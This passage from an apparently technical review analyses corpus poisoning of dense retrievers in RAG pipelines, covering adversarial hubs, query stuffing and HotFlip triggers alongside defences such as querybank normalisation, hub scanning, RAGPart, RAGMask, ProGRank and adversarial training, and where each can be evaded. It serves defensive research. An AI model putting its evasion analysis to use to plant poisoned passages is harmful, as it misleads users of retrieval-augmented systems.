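If a model spreads its vectors evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts should have a cosine near zero. In 768 dimensions, a common size, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.04. Many text encoders are instead anisotropic, meaning that they pack their vectors into a narrow part of the space, so unrelated texts score as fairly similar. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the more anisotropic cosine models were generally easier to attack. Their main comparison was between E5 and MiniLM.

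The known-query experiment gives a rough measure of the effect because it includes the scores, before any optimisation, of attacker messages that are unrelated to the queries.

| Cosine retriever | Average cosine of an unrelated message and a query | nDCG@10 on MS MARCO | Poison hit rate at 10, one passage per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.69 | 0.418 | 42.6% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 0.412 | 17.0% |
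| Arctic | 0.17 | 0.418 | 51.4% |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 0.365 | 12.4% |
| MPNet, cosine version | 0.00 | 0.397 | 5.0% |

A short calculation shows why crowding helps the attacker. Suppose that the query vectors all have length one and that two random queries have an average cosine of r. The squared length of their centroid q̄ is the average of all the pairwise dot products, which is about r when there are many queries. The average cosine between a query and the centroid's direction is then

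(q̄ · q̄) / |q̄| = |q̄| ≈ √r

A passage aimed at the centre of a set of queries has an average cosine with them of 0.14 when r = 0.02 and 0.83 when r = 0.69. If unrelated messages are a fair guide to r, these are roughly the values for MiniLM and E5 respectively. In one of the published E5 examples, the best genuine passage has a cosine of 0.86 with its query, so a passage that is merely central comes close to competing. On MiniLM, stuffed passages had an average cosine of 0.62 with their query and still missed the top ten for two thirds of the queries, so a passage at 0.14 has no realistic chance. Queries about a single topic are closer together than random ones, which raises r and makes a topic attack possible even on MiniLM.

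Arctic does not fit the pattern. It has little anisotropy by this measure but the highest hit rate, perhaps because its genuine passages are easier to outrank. Stuffed passages had about the same average cosine on Arctic as on MiniLM, 0.64, but reached the top ten for 90% of the queries on Arctic and a third on MiniLM. The hit rate depends on the gap between the similarity at the centre of the target queries and the score of the tenth-ranked genuine passage, and anisotropy affects only one side of that comparison.

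Ben-Tov and Sharif describe a correlation and leave the question of cause to future work. E5 also has nearly five times as many parameters as MiniLM and twice as many embedding dimensions. A causal test would train the same encoder with and without a loss term that spreads the embeddings evenly, then attack both versions. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest such training as a defence but did not train a model this way. They cite work on text clustering in which anisotropy seemed unrelated to ordinary performance.

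### Natural and adversarial hubs

In high-dimensional spaces, some vectors, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Hubs occur without any attacker, and in image and music search they cause the same few items to turn up for unrelated queries. An attacker who moves a passage's embedding toward the centroid of many query embeddings is trying to create a hub.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, did this with images. They altered a picture slightly to bring its vector close to the centroid of 100 captions, then added it to a gallery of 5,000 images that users search with text. On ImageBind, an encoder that maps text, images and sound to one space, the altered picture ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 test captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

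The average cosine similarities explain the result. Two random captions have an average cosine of 0.219, from which the square-root rule predicts an average of 0.47 between a caption and the centre of all captions. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. A caption and the image it describes average only 0.311, because ImageBind keeps text and images in separate regions. The altered picture averaged 0.392 with the captions, so it was typically closer to a caption than the correct image was.

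Text retrieval does not have this gap between regions, and the attacker has to choose words instead of making tiny changes to pixels. Both differences make text hubs weaker. When Zhang and colleagues used images as queries to search other images, the altered picture ranked first for only 5.5% of queries. It reached the top ten for 88%, but the gallery held 200 images, so the 88% would probably be much lower in a large collection.

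The distance function can create another kind of hub. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) considers an attacker who adds vectors directly to a database, without finding a text for them. The region around the centroid of the stored vectors is almost empty, and vectors placed there become the nearest neighbours of most queries. This happens because two vectors at straight-line distance R from the centre, in unrelated directions, are about 1.4R apart, while the centre is only R from each. The attacker gains from a short vector here, so an upper limit on length would not help. Scaling every stored vector to length one would move the added vector away from the centre, leaving it only the advantage given by the square-root rule.

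### Scores that demote hubs

Several corrections lower the score of items that are close to everything. *Querybank normalisation*, which *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) introduced to improve ordinary image and video search, compares each item with a bank of typical queries. If the top result for a new query q is an item that also came first for some query in the bank, the system rescores the items:

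score(q, p) = exp(β · sim(q, p)) / Σ_b exp(β · sim(b, p))

The sum runs over the bank queries b closest to item p, and β sets the strength of the correction. An item similar to many bank queries has a large denominator and falls in the ranking.

CSLS, an older correction, subtracts instead of dividing. Its score, omitting a term that is the same for all items, is 2 · sim(q, p) − r(p), where r(p) is the item's average similarity to its nearest queries. Local scaling also judges a similarity against the item's neighbourhood. An invented example with two bank queries and β = 10 shows what both scores do.

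| Item | Similarity to the user's query | Similarity to each bank query | Querybank score | CSLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine item | 0.31 | 0.10 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hub for all queries | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Hub for one topic | 0.39 | 0.10 | 9.09 | 0.68 |

Both corrections push the general hub below the genuine item. Neither affects the single-topic hub, because the bank contains no queries about that topic. A real system might not apply the querybank correction here, since the single-topic hub never came first for a bank query. The uncorrected similarity also favours that hub.

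Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they tested querybank normalisation on ImageBind. They built two kinds of topic hub, one for captions that contain a certain word and one for groups of about 25 captions with similar meaning. Each row of the table is for one added image.

| Hub and the captions it targets | Hit rate at 1, no defence | Hit rate at 1, defence | Hit rate at 10, no defence | Hit rate at 10, defence |
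|---|---|---|---|---|
| All captions | 85.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| Captions with a chosen word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| Captions with similar meaning | 100.0% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% |

On a clean gallery, the correction raised the share of captions whose correct image ranked first from 48.4% to 49.9%, because it also demotes natural hubs. It barely worked against the topic hubs, even though Zhang and colleagues had not designed them to evade it. These hubs were optimised on the captions they targeted, which makes the attack look stronger. But in a separate test without the correction, hubs built from another dataset's captions still ranked first for 72% to 97% of the captions in the matching group.

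The defence also takes a lot of computation. The bank has to represent everything users might ask, and the system has to compare the bank with every item again whenever someone adds to the collection. If an operator updates only occasionally, new poison stays uncorrected until the next update. A variant that uses only part of the bank is more than 100 times faster, but the general hub's hit rate at 10 was 45.2% against it, compared with 12.2% against the full bank. Zhang and colleagues expect an adaptive attack to do better still, but did not build one.

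A larger bank might catch more topic hubs, but it has to match real queries closely. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) found much poorer retrieval when the bank came from a different dataset. *Balance Act* (2023) adds a second bank made of gallery items, also to correct natural hubs. With any bank, a correction strong enough to demote a topic hub would also demote a passage that answers most questions about the topic well, because that passage is close to all of them too.

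### Scanning the collection for hubs

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that searches for hubs before users encounter them. It runs a sample of queries against the index and counts how often each item appears in the results, giving more weight to high ranks. It compares each count with the median because a few extreme hubs would distort the mean. It also checks whether an item appears for queries on unrelated subjects and whether it still appears after small random changes to the queries. The operator can then delete a flagged item or subtract a penalty from its similarity score.

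The scanner found 90% of the hubs made with Zhang and colleagues' method when allowed to flag 0.2% of the collection, and all of them when allowed to flag 0.4%. When it counted separately within each subject area, it found every topic hub that the overall count had missed. This addresses the main weakness of querybank normalisation, provided that the operator's subject areas are at least as narrow as the attacker's topic.

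A flagging rate of 0.2% on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO means about 17,700 flagged passages, nearly all of them clean if the attacker added ten. Deleting or penalising them could remove useful text. Text hubs may also be harder to find than the hubs in this test. Habler and colleagues put the hit rate of a typical adversarial hub at 20% to 50% of queries or more. Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised 100 passages against Arctic for unrelated queries, and together these reached 18.6% of the queries, or about 0.2% each if they shared them evenly. That rate is far above the average for a passage in such a large collection, but much less conspicuous than that of a typical adversarial hub.

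None of these methods helps much when the attacker targets a single known question. The passage needs to rank highly only for that question, so a count over thousands of other queries does not make it look suspicious.

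## Rescoring passages under masking, splitting and random noise

Length limits and hub counts are checks on a passage's vector. Several newer defences instead disturb the passage or the encoder and measure how far the passage's score drops. They rely on the assumption that an optimised passage's score depends on a few words, so splitting the passage, masking part of it or adding random noise to the encoder should lower that score much more than it would lower a genuine passage's.

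Practical RAG pipelines already do some of this, since they usually split long documents into chunks before encoding them, and many then rerank the results with a second model. Most poisoning studies leave out these steps, and *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing attacks lose much of their effect when they are included. Chunking alone is a weak defence, though, because each chunk is ranked separately, and a chunk that contains the whole trigger can still come first.

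### Splitting and voting: RAGPart

RAGPart, the first of two defences by Pathmanathan and colleagues, cuts each document into N fragments and encodes each fragment separately. It then averages the vectors in every possible group of g fragments (the paper uses k for g). With five fragments in groups of three, each document has ten averaged vectors instead of one. The system builds ten indexes, one for each choice of fragment positions, and retrieves a top-k list from each. The documents that appear in the most lists form the final top-k.

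The design relies on a fragment's vector staying close to the whole document's vector. Contriever's developers trained it for this by treating a document and a random portion of it as a matching pair. Pathmanathan and colleagues observed similar behaviour in retrievers trained differently.

The RAGPart paper compares its method with a simpler scheme that joins the fragments in a group and encodes the joined text. An optimised trigger stays intact in the joined text and can still dominate its vector. RAGPart encodes the trigger's fragment separately, and the other fragments in the group then dilute its effect.

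### The counting condition

The argument for RAGPart's robustness counts the groups that a poison document can win. Write C(N, g) for the number of ways to choose g fragments out of N, and n for the number of fragments that contain poison. If the text is joined before encoding, a single poisoned fragment is assumed to spoil the group, so the number of poisoned groups is

x = C(N, g) − C(N − n, g)

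For RAGPart, the analysis assumes that a group counts as poisoned only if it has at least two poisoned fragments. The groups with exactly one therefore come off the total as well:

x = C(N, g) − C(N − n, g) − n · C(N − n, g − 1)

With N = 5, g = 3 and two poisoned fragments, there are C(5, 3) = 10 groups. Only one avoids both poisoned fragments, so joining the text gives 10 − 1 = 9 poisoned groups. Of these, 2 · C(3, 2) = 6 contain exactly one poisoned fragment, which leaves RAGPart with 9 − 6 = 3 poisoned groups.

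Suppose that without an attack all ten lists contain the same documents. A poison document enters x of them and each time pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine document, leaving that document with 10 − x votes. The genuine document wins if x is less than five. RAGPart meets this condition with three poisoned groups, while the joined-text scheme fails it with nine. Joining the text would need at least 11 fragments to meet the condition at this group size.

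With several poison documents, the genuine document can lose votes to all of them, so the condition becomes x < C(N, g) / (a + 1), where a is the number of poison documents. Two poison documents satisfy it because 3 is less than 10/3. Even if they never enter the same list, the genuine document keeps four votes and each of them gets three. Three poison documents violate the condition because 3 is more than 10/4, and they can reduce the genuine document to two votes, depending on where their poisoned fragments are.

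PoisonedRAG adds five passages per question, and Pathmanathan and colleagues use three poison documents per query in their own tests. If each document has two poisoned fragments, the condition covers neither set-up. It also assumes that every list contains the same genuine documents. In practice, a relevant document may make the top-k in only some of the groups and so start with fewer than ten votes.

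Most of the argument depends on the assumption that one poisoned fragment in a group is harmless, which the analysis does not prove. At g = 1 the formula gives zero poisoned groups, although two of the five groups then contain only poison. Whether the assumption holds depends on the scores. In an invented example, a poison document has two poisoned fragments and three off-topic fragments that score 0.1 each, and a genuine document scores 0.5 in every group. Because the dot product is linear, the score of an averaged vector is the average of the fragments' scores.

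| Fragments in the group | Number of groups | Score if a poisoned fragment scores 0.9 | Score if a poisoned fragment scores 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None poisoned | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One poisoned | 6 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Two poisoned | 3 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Groups in which the poison outranks the genuine document | | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

At 0.9 the assumption holds, and the poison wins three groups. Above 1.3, one poisoned fragment is enough, and RAGPart is no better than joining the text. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an attacker would need fragments with unusually long vectors, which are hard to produce and easy to detect. On Contriever, however, an optimiser produces long vectors anyway.

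A cosine retriever caps each fragment's score at one, but it may rescale the averaged vector to length one. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a short vector, so rescaling raises its score. Suppose that in the 0.9 example the off-topic fragments have a cosine of 0.8 among themselves and zero with the poisoned fragment, and that the genuine document's fragments also have a cosine of 0.8 among themselves. After rescaling, a group with one poisoned fragment scores 0.51 and the genuine document 0.54, so the gap shrinks from 0.13 to about 0.02.

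The vote lacks the guarantee of the older defence that inspired it, which trains separate models on separate parts of the training data and takes their majority decision. That guarantee applies to a single decision. In retrieval, a poison document that ranks fifth in every list still gets every vote and can enter the final top five. Returning a single document would restore the guarantee, as Pathmanathan and colleagues point out, but it would badly hurt ordinary retrieval. Separate work on formal certificates for ranking addresses this problem directly.

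### Averaging does most of the work

Tests of different settings suggest that RAGPart's protection comes from averaging rather than voting. Pathmanathan and colleagues ran these tests on FiQA, a collection of 57,638 financial documents, against their own attack, AdvRAGgen, in which a language model paraphrases a document so that the retriever ranks it highly. The figures match those they report elsewhere for multilingual E5. Clean success is the share of queries for which the retriever found at least one relevant document when the collection contained no poisoned documents.

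| Fragments N | Group size g | Groups | Condition for two poisoned fragments | Poison hit rate | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | – | 95% | 74% |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | met | 14% | 60% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | not met | 7% | 60% |
| 10 | 3 | 120 | met | 14% | 45% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | not met | 1% | 39% |
| 20 | 3 | 1,140 | met | 9% | 26% |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | not met | 1% | 21% |

When the group contains all the fragments, there is only one group, so there is no vote and the counting condition fails. The poison hit rate is still lower than with smaller groups. With five fragments, dropping the vote halves the poison hit rate without reducing clean success, and the system needs only one vector per document.

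Clean success depends mainly on how many fragments the document is split into. A 100-word passage has 20 words per fragment when split into five, but only five words per fragment when split into 20. Very short fragments lose the context that the encoder needs. Averaging the fragment scores also penalises a genuine document that answers the question in one sentence and discusses something else in the rest, because its scores closely resemble those of a document with a trigger in one place.

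The joined-text scheme favors clean success over protection against poisoning. On FiQA with Contriever, it kept clean success at 52%, compared with 36% for RAGPart, but its poison hit rate stayed between 47% and 77% across four attacks. A stricter vote that accepts only documents found in all ten lists lowered its poison hit rate to between 20% and 24%, but also lowered its clean success to 35%. The same vote cut RAGPart's clean success to 19%.

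### Masking and rescoring: RAGMask

RAGMask, the second defence, leaves the index unchanged and processes each passage in a shortlist longer than the final top-k.

1. Divide the passage into spans of m tokens, so that a passage of l tokens has l/m spans.
2. Mask one span at a time, encode the rest and compute its similarity to the query.
3. If masking a span lowers the similarity by at least a threshold δ, remove that span for good.
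4. Encode what remains of the passage and use its similarity to the query as the new score.

The system then sorts the shortlist by the new scores and returns the top-k. Suppose a passage has a similarity of 0.88, and masking each of its four spans in turn gives 0.87, 0.88, 0.71 and 0.86. With δ = 0.05, RAGMask removes the third span, and the passage's new score is about 0.71.

When two spans each suffice to match the query, masking one at a time barely changes the score, so RAGMask keeps both. It also removes words from genuine passages, because the span that names the subject of the question often contributes most to their scores too. The threshold has to separate these spans from adversarial ones.

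On FiQA, with spans of 10 tokens and δ = 0.01, the AdvRAGgen hit rate fell from 95% to 7% and clean success from 74% to 66%. Raising δ to 0.05 restored clean success to 73% but raised the hit rate to 28%. With δ = 0.05 and spans of 25 tokens, the hit rate was 9% and clean success 71%, a much better trade-off than with the setting used in the main tests. Longer spans probably help because AdvRAGgen's influence extends over more than ten tokens.

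In these tests, the hit rate with δ = 0.5 was 57% for every span length, which is hard to explain. Removing a few words should almost never lower a cosine by 0.5, especially on an E5 model, where even unrelated texts score around 0.7 according to Ben-Tov and Sharif's figures. RAGMask should therefore remove nothing and leave the hit rate at 95%. Some of the reported reduction may come from something other than masking.

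### Results on four retrievers

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences on Contriever, ANCE, multilingual E5 and GTE-large, using the full Natural Questions collection and FiQA. They sampled 512 queries and chose three random, irrelevant documents for each. The attacker modified these documents to make the retriever return them for the query, using a HotFlip trigger in one place, a HotFlip trigger spread through the document, query stuffing or AdvRAGgen.

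The table gives the highest poison hit rate among the four attacks in each setting, alongside clean success. RAGPart used five fragments in groups of three.

| Collection and retriever | Hit rate, no defence | Hit rate, RAGPart | Hit rate, RAGMask | Clean success, no defence | Clean success, RAGPart | Clean success, RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Contriever | 91% | 6% | 9% | 78% | 54% | 69% |
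| Natural Questions, ANCE | 79% | 3% | 8% | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Natural Questions, E5 | 81% | 8% | 9% | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| Natural Questions, GTE-large | 70% | 5% | 7% | 69% | 49% | 59% |
| FiQA, Contriever | 95% | 11% | 7% | 58% | 36% | 41% |
| FiQA, ANCE | 86% | 4% | 5% | 33% | 17% | 20% |
| FiQA, E5 | 95% | 14% | 7% | 79% | 60% | 67% |
| FiQA, GTE-large | 83% | 6% | 5% | 64% | 43% | 47% |

Both defences cut the hit rate to 14% or less in every case, against attacks as different as gibberish triggers and a copied question. The reduction is too large and consistent to be an accident of one model.

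The defences also greatly reduce clean success, which Pathmanathan and colleagues understate when they conclude that the defences preserve utility. RAGPart lost between 16 and 37 points of clean success. With ANCE on Natural Questions, it found a relevant document for only a third as many queries as before. RAGMask lost between 9 and 20 points, though its clean and attack results may come from different settings, since the paper labels the clean results with a span length of one token and the attack results with ten. The paper also gives two figures for the undefended clean success of E5 on FiQA, 79% in these results and 74% in the tests of settings.

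HotFlip looks weak on E5 and GTE-large, with undefended hit rates of 10% to 28%, because Pathmanathan and colleagues limited how long the optimiser could run. In a smaller test on Natural Questions, running it longer against E5 raised the undefended hit rate from 16% to 90%. Even against this stronger attack, RAGPart kept the hit rate at 2% or below and RAGMask at 6% or below.

The experiments also favour the defences because the poisoned documents started out irrelevant to the query. Everything in them except the added poison lowers their average under RAGPart, and little is left to match the query once RAGMask removes the poison. PoisonedRAG's passages stay on the right subject, and Kumar and Sahaym found that most of them rank high even without the copied question. Pathmanathan and colleagues accept that their defences cannot stop a passage such as one that gives Berlin as the capital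 of France, which the retriever ranks highly because it is similar to the question. They argue that only a defence at the generation stage can deal with it.

They did not test either defence against an attack designed to defeat it. Their longer HotFlip runs and spread-out triggers strengthen attacks on the undefended retriever, and the objective still scores the document as a whole. An adaptive attacker would optimise the averaged score that RAGPart uses, or make the passage match the query in several places. The argument that the long-vector route is difficult applies to only one such attack, and does not cover passages that stay on topic in every fragment.

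### Random noise and gradients: ProGRank

ProGRank does not rewrite the passage but penalises instability. Yin and colleagues compute the cosine of the query and passage vectors R times under mild random disturbance. Each run drops some of the passage's tokens at random or switches off random parts of the encoder's computation, as many networks do during training. The strongest setting does both.

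For each of the R runs, the defence computes the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters of one small normalisation layer in the encoder, then compares these gradients rather than the scores. The gradient describes how the score would change if those parameters changed slightly, but the parameters stay fixed. If the passage's similarity comes from many parts of the text, the R gradients should be much alike. If it depends on a few tokens, the gradient should change sharply whenever the disturbance affects one of them.

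Write g₁, …, g_R for the gradients and ḡ for their average. ProGRank computes two penalties. One measures how well the gradients agree in direction and size:

Rep = |ḡ| / √(average of |g_r|²), P_rep = −log Rep

Rep equals one if all the gradients are identical and falls towards zero as they cancel out. The other penalty looks at the worst runs. Each run gets a stability value, and ProGRank takes the 10th percentile of these values, called c:

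c_r = exp(−4 · |g_r − ḡ| / |ḡ|)

P = (−log c) / c, P_dr = 6P / (P + 6)

Dividing by c makes the penalty grow quickly as stability falls, and the last formula keeps it below six. The final score is

score = s(q, p) − w · (P_dr + P_rep)

The factor w is meant to limit the penalties to passages with high similarity s, since only these can enter the top-k. It equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − μ))), where μ is roughly the score of the √M-th best of M candidates.

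In an invented example with four runs and gradients of two numbers, the optimised passage has the gradient (1, 3) in three runs and (1, 0) in the run where the disturbance affects its key tokens. The genuine passage has (1, 0.3) in three runs and (1, 0) in the other. Because there are so few runs, the lowest stability value replaces the 10th percentile. Both passages have w = 0.5.

| | Optimised passage | Genuine passage |
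|---|---|---|
| Similarity s | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Rep | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| P_rep | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Lowest stability value c | 0.026 | 0.416 |
| P_dr | 5.76 | 1.56 |
| Final score | −2.04 | 0.01 |

The genuine passage scores much higher, and almost all of the difference comes from P_dr. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that, when they removed one penalty at a time, removing P_dr hurt the results more than removing P_rep.

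The example also shows how heavy the penalties are. Cosine scores can differ by at most two, and among the top candidates they usually differ by a few tenths, while the penalty terms can differ by several points. A relevant passage with less steady gradients can therefore fall below an irrelevant one. The gate does little to prevent this. Yin and colleagues describe w as close to one for high-scoring passages and close to zero for low-scoring ones, but with cosine scores s − μ is small. A passage 0.2 above μ gets a w of 0.55 and one 0.2 below gets 0.45, so the gate roughly halves the penalty for nearly every passage.

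Yin and colleagues present instability as a useful signal against passages produced by optimisation, but they do not claim that poisoned passages are guaranteed to be unstable. Every attack in their tests includes optimised tokens, so the results do not show how ProGRank treats a passage that consists of a copied question and fluent false text.

### ProGRank's tests

The retrieval tests of ProGRank used Contriever, DPR and BGE on HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, with 50 clean passages plus the poison as candidates for each query. ProGRank lowered the poison hit rate and poison recall on all three collections, most of all on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, the poison hit rate at 50 fell to about 30%.

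Hit rate at 50 is a strict measure in a pool with only 50 clean passages, because the top 50 is free of poison only if every clean passage outranks every poison passage. ProGRank therefore ranked all of the poison below every clean passage for about 70% of queries, and its hit rate at any smaller cut-off can be no higher than 30%. The reported hit rate at 50 is an average over many settings, some weaker than the one Yin and colleagues finally chose.

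It is also an average over few queries. They used 20 of the 100 queries per collection to analyse retrieval and choose the settings, so one query is worth five points. They kept the other 80 for testing answers.

In the answer tests, the language model received the top five passages, and an attack counted as successful if the reply contained the attacker's answer and not the correct one. With ProGRank, attacks not designed to counter it had an average success rate of 1.1% on HotpotQA, 0% on Natural Questions and 3.3% on MS MARCO, compared with 88%, 68% and 80% without a defence.

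Yin and colleagues then ran an attack designed to evade ProGRank. Answer attack success rose to 3.0%, 1.6% and 4.9% on the same three collections. With a language model as judge, attack success rose from zero to 1.6%, 3.4% and 1.9%. The share of correct answers was about two points lower than under the ordinary attacks.

These are small increases, and the test goes further than any published with RAGPart or RAGMask. It is still weak evidence of robustness, because Yin and colleagues do not explain how the attack works or report its poison hit rate or its success against an undefended retriever. An attack that gives up similarity to gain stability may have a low success rate because its passages are rarely retrieved even without a defense.

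An optimiser could plausibly reward stability without losing much. Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE averages gradients to improve the search, and this already favours tokens that work in more than one wording. If the averaging also makes the passages less sensitive to missing tokens, the premise behind all three defences is weaker for GASLITE than for HotFlip. None of the three sets of experiments included GASLITE.

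### Computing costs

RAGPart does most of its computation in advance. Pathmanathan and colleagues give an example with a million documents, each split into five fragments that are combined in groups of three, where encoding a fragment takes a billion operations. Joining the text of each group before encoding takes 3 × 10¹⁶ operations for the whole collection, because the encoder runs on every group. RAGPart encodes each fragment once and then averages the embeddings, which takes 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. The averaging adds almost nothing, so the total is about the same as for an undefended system that encodes each document once.

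At search time, RAGPart compares the query with ten vectors per document instead of one, which increases the Natural Questions index from 2.7 million to 27 million vectors. With 512 numbers per vector, exhaustive search takes about 10¹⁰ operations per query, against 10⁹ without the defence. A dot-product retriever doing exhaustive search needs to store only five vectors per document, because it can average the fragment scores in each combination instead of storing the averaged vectors.

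RAGMask has to run the encoder for every query, once for each span in each shortlisted passage. With 20 shortlisted passages of 100 tokens and spans of ten tokens, that is 200 encoder runs, plus up to 20 more to rescore the cleaned passages. At the operation count per document in the example above, this comes to about 10¹² operations, a hundred times what RAGPart needs at search time. An operator could encode the masked versions in advance, because they do not depend on the query, but would then have to store ten extra vectors for every passage.

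ProGRank requires the most computation of the three. Its chosen setting uses 20 random runs, so a pool of 50 clean and five poison passages needs 1,100 scores, each with a gradient. Yin and colleagues measured an average of 4.7 seconds per query for the complete pipeline when it reranked every candidate on a small Nvidia workstation. They suggest retrieving a limited set of candidates first and probing only the highest-scoring ones, so that the computation would not grow with the collection. Computing the gradients requires the retriever's weights, but an operator who rents a closed retriever can compute them on a different one.

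## Adversarial training of retrievers and rankers

Adversarial training changes the retriever itself, whereas masking, splitting and random noise leave it as it is and add work at indexing or search time. Developers include attacks in the training data so that the model gives poison passages lower scores. Search runs at its usual speed, but the operator has to re-encode the whole collection because every passage vector changes. The main doubt is whether a model trained against one attack also resists others.

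### Where adversarial examples enter the loss

Developers usually train dense retrievers with a contrastive loss. Each training example consists of a query q, a relevant passage p⁺ and a set N of irrelevant passages, called negatives. In the form that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised dense retrieval with conterfactual contrastive learning*, give, the loss for one query is

ℓ(q, p⁺, N) = −log [ exp s(q, p⁺) / (exp s(q, p⁺) + Σ exp s(q, p⁻)) ]

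The sum runs over the negatives p⁻ in N. The fraction is the relevant passage's share of the total, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one. Developers often divide all the scores by a small number called the temperature, which magnifies the differences between them.

In an invented example with a temperature of 0.05, the relevant passage scores 0.80 and two negatives score 0.50 and 0.40. The loss is about 0.003, so the model learns almost nothing from this query. A poison passage that scores 0.85 would still rank first, but it does not affect the loss because it is not in the negative set N. If the developer adds it to N, the loss rises to 1.31 and the poison accounts for 73% of the softmax total. Each negative's share determines how strongly training lowers its score, so nearly all of the correction goes to the poison.

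Many developers already use hard negatives, which are plausible passages that do not answer the query. In a 2026 survey of robust training for retrievers, Tran and colleagues listed only hard negatives and training on misspelled text. But hard negatives are ordinary text and do not cover the odd word combinations that an optimiser finds. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained all their retrievers on data with seven negatives chosen for each query. HotFlip still moved every irrelevant passage they tested to first place on the retriever that had no adversarial training.

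Adding poison to the negatives requires a complete poison passage. Tamber and colleagues instead alter each training passage slightly and penalise the model if the altered copy p′ outscores the original p:

penalty = w · max(0, s(q, p′) − s(q, p))²

The weight w sets the strength of the training. In their experiments, it was 65,536 for one kind of edit on retrievers. Such a large weight makes sense because cosine scores are close together. If an edit raises the score by 0.01, the squared difference is 0.0001 and the penalty is about 6.6. For query stuffing, they instead copy the query into an irrelevant passage and penalise the model if that passage outscores the relevant one.

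Adversarial examples can also enter before there is any text. Training can shift the token vectors inside the encoder in the direction that raises the loss most. The fast gradient sign method computes the shift in one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ)

Here x stands for the token vectors, ∇ₓ ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and ε limits the size of the shift. Lupart and Clinchant studied this method for neural retrieval in 2023, but according to Tamber and colleagues, they did so to improve ordinary search rather than robustness. Projected gradient descent, a related method, starts from a random shift, follows the gradient, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves a ball of radius ε. Tamber and colleagues take a single step of this kind and train on the sum of the losses on the original and shifted tokens.

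### The min-max objective and its cost

All of these methods approximate one objective. Write θ for the retriever's weights and B for the set of texts that the attacker could add:

min over θ of the average over training queries of [ max over p′ in B of ℓ(q, p⁺, N ∪ {p′}) ]

The attack (the inner maximum) finds the passage that hurts the current model most, and training (the outer minimum) adjusts the weights to reduce that harm. For an image, B is usually a small range around the original pixels. A corpus-poisoning attacker can add any text, so B includes everything the attacker could write and can't be searched exactly.

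Even an approximate search for poison passages is slow. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues, 2025), an accelerated version of HotFlip took 448 seconds per passage on average across six collections, while the paper's own attack, which searches in continuous embedding space, took 117 seconds. Generating one poison passage for each of 7,000 training pairs, one at a time on the same hardware, would take HotFlip 36 days and the faster attack nine and a half days. MS MARCO has about 533,000 training pairs, which would take the faster attack almost two years.

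Generating each adversarial passage only once does not satisfy the training objective, which requires a new attack at every training step. The weights change at each step, and the worst passage for the old weights may be harmless against the new ones.

To reduce computation, developers weaken the search for adversarial passages during training. Some generate the poison passages before training and never update them. Others make one edit per passage, where a real attacker would make dozens. Using single edits and single-step embedding shifts, Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever of about 110 million parameters in 20 hours on one GPU. A reranker with 600 million parameters took 40 hours on four GPUs.

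Embedding shifts take little compute because they skip the search for words, but they may miss the attacks that matter. Tamber and colleagues' medium setting for retrievers limits the shift to about 0.004. Replacing one token with another probably moves its vector much further, so the model learns to be stable in a region that contains no other text.

### Poison passages as extra negatives

Li, Lupart and colleagues generated one poison passage for each of 7,000 relevant passages from MS MARCO. They added these passages as negatives and fine-tuned SimLM, a dense retriever, with the ordinary contrastive loss. Their attack's success rate fell on all six test collections, with an average relative drop of 7.9%. The average nDCG@10 rose by 0.002, so the training did no measurable harm to ordinary search.

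The reduction is small. Li, Lupart and colleagues count an attack as successful when the poison passage outranks the lowest-ranked relevant passage, which is a different measure from the poison hit rate. This is easy when a query has many relevant passages, since some rank far down the list. On the 2019 test queries of the TREC Deep Learning track, which have about 95 relevant passages each, passages made with random noise succeeded for 74% of the rankings but reached the top ten for only 2%. Their own attack succeeded for 98% and reached the top ten for 43%. A relative reduction of 7.9% from 98% would leave about 90%. They do not report how the training changed the share of queries with poison in the top ten.

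Li, Lupart and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They do not mention testing the new model against HotFlip or say whether they generated new poison passages for it. If they reused the old ones, the test measures how well the model resists passages written for its predecessor, which is easier than resisting an attacker who has the new weights.

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, trained a retriever against false statements instead of optimised text. Their system is not the fluency filter of the same name that Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented. They had a language model rewrite relevant passages in three ways: by adding made-up facts, by reversing key facts, or by inserting faulty reasoning. They then fine-tuned MiniLM with a triplet loss:

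L = max(0, s(q, p⁻) − s(q, p⁺) + 0.2)

The negative p⁻ was a false version of the relevant passage in 30% of the training triples and a random passage in the rest. The loss is zero only when the relevant passage scores at least 0.2 higher than the negative. If the relevant passage scores 0.70 and its false version scores 0.65, the loss is 0.15, and it reaches zero once the false version's score falls to 0.50.

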